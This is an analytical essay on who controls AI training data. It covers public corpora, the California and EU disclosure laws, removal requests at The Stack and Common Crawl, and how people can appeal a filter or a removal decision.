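Developers can decline to use data that a government supplies. The Publications Office of the EU, for example, offers a corpus of EU publications for training software that classifies and tags documents. Officials choose what the corpus contains, but a developer who finds it too narrow can add other text.

The EU also funds consortia that choose training data. OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Training Data Catalogue* lists datasets that its 20 partners, which include companies, research institutions and supercomputing centres, might use to train multilingual models. Listing a dataset does not mean that the project considers it legally or technically suitable. Separate tasks cover legal compliance and the composition of the training set, and the partners who do that work have more control over the models' content than the officials who fund them.

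Supporters of a larger public role want Europe to build its own version of Common Crawl. Six organisations agreed the text of a declaration, Web Data for European Public AI, in Berlin on 6 October 2026, and 18 more had signed by early December. Masanès writes that Internet Archive Europe signed because societies now keep their record on the web. The declaration is open to groups that help build AI in Europe, including those that archive or search the web. Its signatories therefore know the technical work well, but publishers and people who post online cannot sign in that capacity, even though they supply the pages.

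OpenWebSearch.eu (2025) argues for European web data on the grounds that dependence on American technology companies weakens European businesses and endangers democratic debate. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Warum es mehr digitale Souveränität bei Webdaten braucht* (2026), a policy paper from a German political foundation, discusses how Europe could finance, build and run an open alternative. Even if the servers and funding moved to Europe, someone would still have to decide how to rank websites, how many pages to take from each and what to do about languages with few links. If Europe gave this work to a consortium, engineers would probably make most of those decisions, as they do at Common Crawl.

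Museums, libraries and archives offer an example of wider consultation. Europeana's *The case for Public AI* describes an assembly on culture and AI that has involved more than 400 heritage professionals since May 2025. The first results showed where participants agreed, disagreed or were unsure. A similar assembly could help set priorities for a public corpus, but it would need members of the public as well as professionals to represent the people whose culture the corpus contains.

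South Korea treats cultural data partly as a matter of national control. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, calls culture "soft infrastructure", meaning the technical systems and rules that determine whether cultural works circulate and whether their creators get credit. Korean music and drama reach the world through recommendation systems that foreign companies own. Noh cites an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets that found wrong licence categories in over half of cases and missing attribution in more than 70%. Noh recommends South Korea's model, based partly on its AI Basic Act, to other countries that want more control over how AI developers use their culture.

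South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026 and directs the science minister to promote the production and distribution of training data. Public agencies were already doing this. The National Institute of Korean Language publishes text and speech collections, and another agency runs AI-Hub, a website of government-funded datasets. Some contain regional speech, such as that of Jeju island, which a commercial developer might have little reason to record. The agencies choose which collections to fund, so the funding mainly benefits groups whose language or art the state considers worth preserving. National control of training data would not in itself give a Korean musician a say over how developers use a song.

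### Public authority and political control

Government rules have serious advantages over a word list that one company wrote and others copied. Elected governments have a mandate that the engineers who write filters lack, courts can review what officials do, and a public rule can apply equally to every developer.

China's standard applies equal rules but lacks a democratic mandate. It is more open than many private filters, since anyone can read its thresholds and the names of the organisations that drafted it. But one of its content categories, "harming the national image", can cover accurate criticism of the government, and another covers anything else that law or regulation prohibits. If critics' posts pushed a forum over the 5% limit, the critics would have to complain to institutions of the state they had criticised. Waight and colleagues studied state media rather than the 5% limit,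 and the limit's separate effect on models remains unknown.

In the United States, an elected president issued the order and GSA changed its clause after public comment, which is real accountability, though the best-organised commenters were companies that sell AI. The remaining danger is the discretion officials have. Under the final clause, the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and suspend their use at any time. Vendors can rely on their contracts in a dispute, but the order gives no one else enforceable rights. A later president could keep the same powers and target another ideology instead of DEI.

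Europe has stronger legal protection for people whose data is in a corpus, which makes a public corpus harder to build. OpenWebSearch.eu complains that complex copyright, data protection and liability laws deter newcomers. A public archive exempt from those laws would be easier to run but would lose much of what makes public authority attractive. Funding also gives governments influence over content without a formal rule, because a steward that depends on one ministry may avoid material the ministry dislikes. The European proposals are too new to show how well their managers would resist such pressure.

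National rules also leave out people in other countries. *全球AI监管的下半场* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports a warning from the UN's trade and development agency that developing countries may supply valuable data while having little say over its use. The article also quotes Sean Hill, head of a research-data company, who wants data certified by reviewers with no stake in the result. They would check specific, verifiable statements instead of giving an overall score. Reviewers could check licences or the share of pages in each language this way, but they could not check harm to the national image or ideological neutrality until someone had defined those terms much more precisely.

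Governments pose the least risk of political control when they supply public training data, because developers can reject a biased dataset but must follow a binding rule to operate legally. Public data can still influence models. In an experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on government-scripted news shifted a model's answers. A government that publishes training data should therefore label its own text clearly, and the label should stay with the text when others copy it, so developers can decide how much of it to use.

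## Disclosure, removal and appeal

A published rule, or a label on government text, helps only people who can act on it. Someone who objects to a decision about shared training data has to learn that it was made and why, find someone to ask for a change, and get an answer. Even if the answer is yes, the change still has to reach other people's copies of the data and the models already trained on them.

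The woman who wrote about contraceptive side effects can look up the forum's address in Common Crawl's public index to see whether the crawler fetched the page with her post. Anyone can download FineWeb, so she can also check whether the post is there. If it is in the archive but missing from FineWeb, one of Hugging Face's rules removed it. Hugging Face has published its code, so someone who can program could run the post through the rules to see which one it fails. This wouldn't work if the post was removed as a near-duplicate, because the software keeps a random copy from each cluster of near-duplicates. If OpenAI or Google keeps a corpus private, she has to rely on what the company discloses.

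### What developers have to publish

Researchers asked for better documentation long before any law required it. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's builders answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data and who will maintain it. BigCode's governance card also covers who could make decisions and who paid. Both kinds of document are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act and California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) oblige developers to publish summaries of their training data.

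| Document | Sources of the data | Reasons for choices | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The builders' own description | Purpose of the dataset, and how the builders selected and cleaned the data | Whether people can withdraw consent |
| BigCode's governance card | GitHub, with the origin of each item | Licence rule and privacy measures | How to make a request |
| EU summary | Names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | No general duty to give them | How the developer respects opt-outs |
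| California summary | Sources or owners of datasets | Purpose of the data and of any cleaning | No duty to offer it |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must address 12 topics, including the number of data points, when they collected the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that a company may also have to comply if it materially modifies someone else's model. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

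The first filings were brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size as trillions of tokens. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave details about particular datasets. This probably affected other companies' filings too, because according to Goodwin, many developers had been waiting to see what the large ones did and were likely to copy them.

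The EU form is more demanding. In its template, the European Commission asks developers to list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. Many publishers could learn from a complete list whether a developer had used their sites, but none of the summaries AIAL reviewed included one. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

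OpenAI's summaries for two older models, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), are dated late July, just before enforcement began. Its later summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Unless OpenAI updates that summary, it will not show whether a filter changed between releases.

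The December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, provides a baseline from just before these laws began to have an effect. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that individual companies became more secretive. Orr notes that training data, particularly how companies acquire it, remained one of the most opaque subjects.

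### Missing reasons and trade secrets

Orr doubts that longer lists of datasets would help, because they would still leave out the reasons for including anything. People build datasets by trial and error and then document the work as if it had followed an orderly plan, so readers cannot see where the builders might have chosen differently. Orr calls the current disclosures "transparency theater," a phrase borrowed from Douek.

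This criticism fits the EU summaries better than the California law, which requires developers to explain the purpose of any cleaning. But section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets, and a developer could probably comply by writing that it filters text to improve quality. That explanation would be of no use to the woman. Dolma's builders said they set a loose toxicity cut-off because they were short of text, so a critic could ask them to collect more.

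Developers object that detailed disclosure would give away trade secrets. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California three days before its training data law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law is too vague and unconstitutionally forces it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish.

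In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. On 18 November a federal appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that ruling. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

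LawAI, a research institute, notes that xAI's reading of the First Amendment in this case would also call into question newer AI transparency laws in California and New York. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) supports the law partly because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a developer removed text about biological weapons. That is a good reason for disclosure, but a high-level summary would be poor evidence that the text had been removed.

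The trade-secret argument is stronger for some facts than for others. A list of sources and their proportions could save a rival months of experiments. Disclosing that the company uses a list of sexual words, and why, would help a rival very little but would give people enough information to object to the list.

Developers also have reason to fear lawsuits. Orr writes that copyright litigation has encouraged opacity, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Companies therefore have a reason to be cautious about disclosing what they copied, but explaining what they left out would add little to the risk.

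### Removing code from The Stack

BigCode made it easy to ask for removal. In November 2022, 19 days after first releasing The Stack, it launched a tool called "Am I in The Stack". A programmer enters a GitHub username to see which of the account's repositories are in the dataset, then gets a link for requesting removal through GitHub in two clicks. Software checks that the request comes from the same account, and BigCode leaves the code out of later versions. People with other concerns, such as personal information or a wrong licence, can send an email.

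Hughes and colleagues explain that BigCode followed GitHub's practice of letting a repository's owner decide. This allows automatic checking but gives no say to people who contributed to someone else's repository. Code that someone else has copied into another repository can also stay in The Stack after the original author opts out.

Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model. Most programmers may have been content, or they may never have heard of the dataset. All the participants in BigCode's interviews and workshops liked the tool, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But the participants came mainly from North America and Europe, and many were researchers and engineers. Some of the people who opted out thought BigCode should have asked permission first or paid for their code. Others thought their code was too poor to train on.

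A successful request changes only later versions of a dataset. BigCode trained StarCoder on version 1.2, for which it honoured requests received by February 2023. If a programmer asked in March, their code stayed in that version and in StarCoder's training data. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that removing specific information from a trained model is still an unsolved problem.

BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months and require users to adopt each update. It planned to stop distributing the dataset in that form if it could no longer maintain it. This is a clearer commitment than most pools make, but BigCode has no obvious way to check whether users have updated their copies.

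### Common Crawl's dispute with publishers

Publishers have had much more trouble getting pages out of Common Crawl. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' association, wrote in its April 2026 letter *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier "to no avail".

Common Crawl stores many web pages in each WARC file and records their locations in a separate index. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, wrote that Common Crawl cannot edit the files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, staff leave its pages out of later crawls and hide the old ones from the public search tools. This does little to keep the old pages out of training data, because corpus builders usually process whole files, which still contain the pages even if a search of the index returns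 nothing.

The dispute became public in November 2025, when Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had not complied with publishers' removal requests. beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry’s Dirty Work* reproduces part of the article, in which Reisner writes that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers" and masking what the archive contains. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, Common Crawl's lawyer told one group that about half of its members' content had been removed after six months. A publisher was told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. But the archive's content files showed no modifications since 2016.

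Skrenta denied lying and said that nobody at Common Crawl had called the work instantaneous or complete. He wrote that a search result of "no captures" reflects how the index works and does not confirm that a page has gone from the files. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the progress reports. If staff cannot delete pages from published files, "removed" must have meant something else, such as hidden from search. A publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of AI training had no reason to read "removed" that way.

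Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time, and removal seems technically possible. It could publish new files without the disputed pages, but this would be a large job for its small staff. They would have to rebuild parts of the index, and researchers would lose the exact files they had cited.

The two sides also disagree about paywalls. Some sites send the whole article to every visitor, then run code in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler does not run that code, so it saves the full text. Skrenta says the crawler does not log in to sites or go "behind paywalls". That can accurately describe the software, but the archive still includes articles that readers normally have to pay for.

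Common Crawl's main concession has been a public register, begun in September 2025, of every legal opt-out request it has received, so that users of the archive know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). One entry, from the News/Media Alliance, now covers more than 900 news sites. The register could achieve more than hiding pages from search, because developers could use it to remove the listed sites from copies they already have. But the Alliance complains that the register is one of 27 links at the foot of Common Crawl's home page, and that Common Crawl does not tell users to leave the listed sites out of AI training. The Alliance wants the terms of use to forbid such training.

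In June 2026 a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping members' protected content and remove what was already in its datasets (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Digital Content Next's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's assurances amounted to misrepresentation. They also rejected an opt-out, arguing that copyright law requires permission in advance. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, but told a Common Crawl forum that the foundation was helping to develop standards for expressing preferences about AI.

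Common Crawl also has an incentive to keep AI developers happy. The News/Media Alliance calculates from tax filings that donors close to AI companies or data brokers provided over 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024. Skrenta says that donations from outside the founder's family trust cover a small fraction of the foundation's needs and that no donor controls what it removes. Even if he is right, the staff who defend the archive also decide on requests to remove material from it, and publishers have no independent body to appeal to.

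Complete deletion would hinder researchers as well as AI developers, because historians and linguists could not repeat a study of an old crawl without its pages. Moving disputed pages to a restricted archive for approved researchers, much as BigScience planned to do with its hosts, would protect that work better. Publishers who object to any copying would probably still be dissatisfied.

### New refusals and old crawls

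A developer can honour refusals that the archive has not applied. Apertus is a family of open language models that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers collected the available robots.txt files, as of January 2025, for the million English-language web domains that supplied the most text and another million domains in other languages. They then deleted text from sites that refused AI crawlers, including text from crawls going back to 2013. A newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in 2024 could therefore keep its 2015 articles out of the model.

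The developers estimated that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. That loss seems acceptable for a general corpus. It could be larger for a corpus of carefully selected pages such as FineWeb-Edu, where a larger share of the older text came from pages that Common Crawl can no longer fetch.

Removing data from sites that block AI crawlers gives control to whoever runs a site today. If a company buys an old health forum and blocks AI crawlers, it withdraws the posts of people who may have wanted models to learn from them. An author whose forum has closed cannot refuse. Refusals made after January 2025 came too late for the first Apertus models.

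The Apertus developers planned a filter that would remove personal data from a model's answers after people had asked for its deletion. They advised users to download the latest version of the filter every six months, but none was available when they released the models. Such a filter leaves the data in the model itself, and it works only if everyone who runs the model installs it.

Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled its users, to delete algorithms it had developed with their photos. The European Data Protection Board has said that national authorities may in some cases order a developer to delete a model it trained unlawfully on personal data. Because retraining a large model is so expensive, regulators are more likely to use this power against serious violations than to enforce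 one person's request.

### Who can appeal

Removal procedures are open to people with a recognised right over the data. Copyright holders can send legal notices, and repository owners can request removal through BigCode's tool. Hugging Face has a form for people who find their personal information in FineWeb. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires signatories to name a contact for copyright complaints and handle them fairly.

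People whose writing a filter has excluded appear to have no comparable procedure, because none of the main pools seems to offer a formal way for a community to request inclusion and receive a reasoned answer. The closest is Common Crawl's invitation to speakers of under-represented languages to suggest sites. About 43% of the crawled content is in English, and people had asked for more in other languages. Common Crawl does not promise to crawl the suggested sites, and suggestions do not affect the filters that other organisations apply later. Native speakers had more power at BigScience because they set the project's filters, but only while the project lasted.

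Dataset pages on Hugging Face also have public discussion sections. The woman could post there that FineWeb's punctuation rule discards people who write informally. A staff member might agree and change the rule, but if nobody replied, she would have no one else to ask.

Existing law would not do much to help someone whose writing is left out of a training corpus. Copyright lets an author forbid copying but does not oblige anyone to copy. Data protection rights cannot keep a post in a corpus either. Discrimination law might help someone if an employer rejected them because its model misread their dialect. But that claim would be against the employer, and a court would be unlikely to order a change to a web corpus the employer had never handled.

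Social media users have stronger rights than people whose pages are left out of a training corpus. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that deletes a post must generally tell the author why, and all but the smallest platforms must let the author complain. One reason for the difference is that deleting a post from a platform stops people from reading it there, while leaving a page out of a corpus doesn't affect who can read it. Another is that a corpus builder could not send reasons to everyone who wrote the billions of pages involved, since many of those writers are anonymous and there are too many to contact.

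Appeals against a rule would be more practical than appeals about individual pages, and a community could gather the evidence itself if the filter's code is public. Suppose a group of dialect speakers runs 1,000 of its forum posts through a filter, along with 1,000 posts in standard English on similar subjects. The filter removes 400 of the dialect posts and 250 of the others. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

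√(0.40 × 0.60/1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75/1,000) ≈ 0.021

or about two points. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, and the steward would have to defend the rule or change it. A test of this size would cost almost nothing to run. It would still leave the steward to decide who speaks for the dialect, and some speakers might prefer to stay out of the corpus.

### Who is answerable

Several organisations can contribute to the same decision. Suppose Common Crawl archives a page, Hugging Face includes it in a corpus, and a company trains a model on it. Each can truthfully tell the page's author that another organisation also had a choice. In a submission to a British consultation on copyright, Common Crawl argued that whoever trains a model, not the archive, should apply opt-outs. Its terms of use make users indemnify it against claims over AI training. A developer could reply that it relied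 on a public dataset that others had already cleaned.

The Mozilla Foundation believes that Common Crawl and AI developers share responsibility. It suggests that Common Crawl could require developers to state when they have used the archive. This would also make removal easier, because Common Crawl could tell those developers about new requests.

EU data protection law has rules for dividing responsibility, but only for personal data. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data is a controller. Organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree who will handle people's requests, but a person can send a request to any of them. A controller responsible for harm may have to pay the full compensation, and can then recover a share from the others responsible.

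Joint responsibility does not necessarily cover everything that happens to the data. Fashion ID, a clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that the retailer was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

By that reasoning, partners who design a dataset together, as ServiceNow and Hugging Face did in BigCode, are probably joint controllers of the personal data in it. Common Crawl, the groups that build corpora from its data, and model developers are more likely to be separate controllers, because each decides independently what to do with the data. No court has settled this for AI training, and it is uncertain how far EU law applies to an American nonprofit like Common Crawl.

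If a post identifies someone and she wants it erased, she could ask any one of several joint controllers, but she might have to contact separate controllers one by one. A controller normally has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. A controller that made the data public and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that use the data. If a controller refuses her request, she can complain to a data protection authority. These rules give her more than most pools offer voluntarily, but she may not know who has a copy, and if the post was anonymous, anyone she contacts can ask for proof that she wrote it.

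Whoever controls a rule that excludes content should answer for it. Common Crawl should answer for how it ranks sites, and Hugging Face for FineWeb's punctuation rule. An AI developer should answer for choosing the corpus and for any filter it adds, even if it had no part in building the corpus. The developer is also the easiest of the three for the public to identify, so it would be the best place to send complaints, which it could then pass on. No law currently requires developers to pass them on.

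The table compares what each pool offers people who want its content changed. The request procedures are for removal only, unless a cell mentions suggestions for adding text.

| Pool | Learning of a decision | Learning why | Asking for change | Getting an answer | Reaching copies and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Search the index, which may hide pages still in the files | Public explanation of the ranking | Robots.txt or a legal request; speakers can suggest sites | No fixed deadline; some publishers waited over two and a half years | Later crawls change, old files remain |
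| FineWeb | Download and search the corpus | Published code and experiments | Form for personal data; public discussion of other issues | No promise to answer suggestions | Old downloads and trained models remain |
| The Stack | Enter a GitHub username | Published licence rule | Two-click request by the repository's owner | Automatic check of the owner's account | Users must update copies, but models remain |
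| Apertus corpus | Rebuild the corpus with published code | Published rules | Robots.txt or an email | No fixed deadline for most requests | Old crawls cleaned before training; later refusals cannot change the model |
| OpenAI's private corpus | Broad summaries only | Few specific reasons | Robots.txt, privacy or copyright request | Legal deadline for personal data in the EU | Outsiders cannot check |
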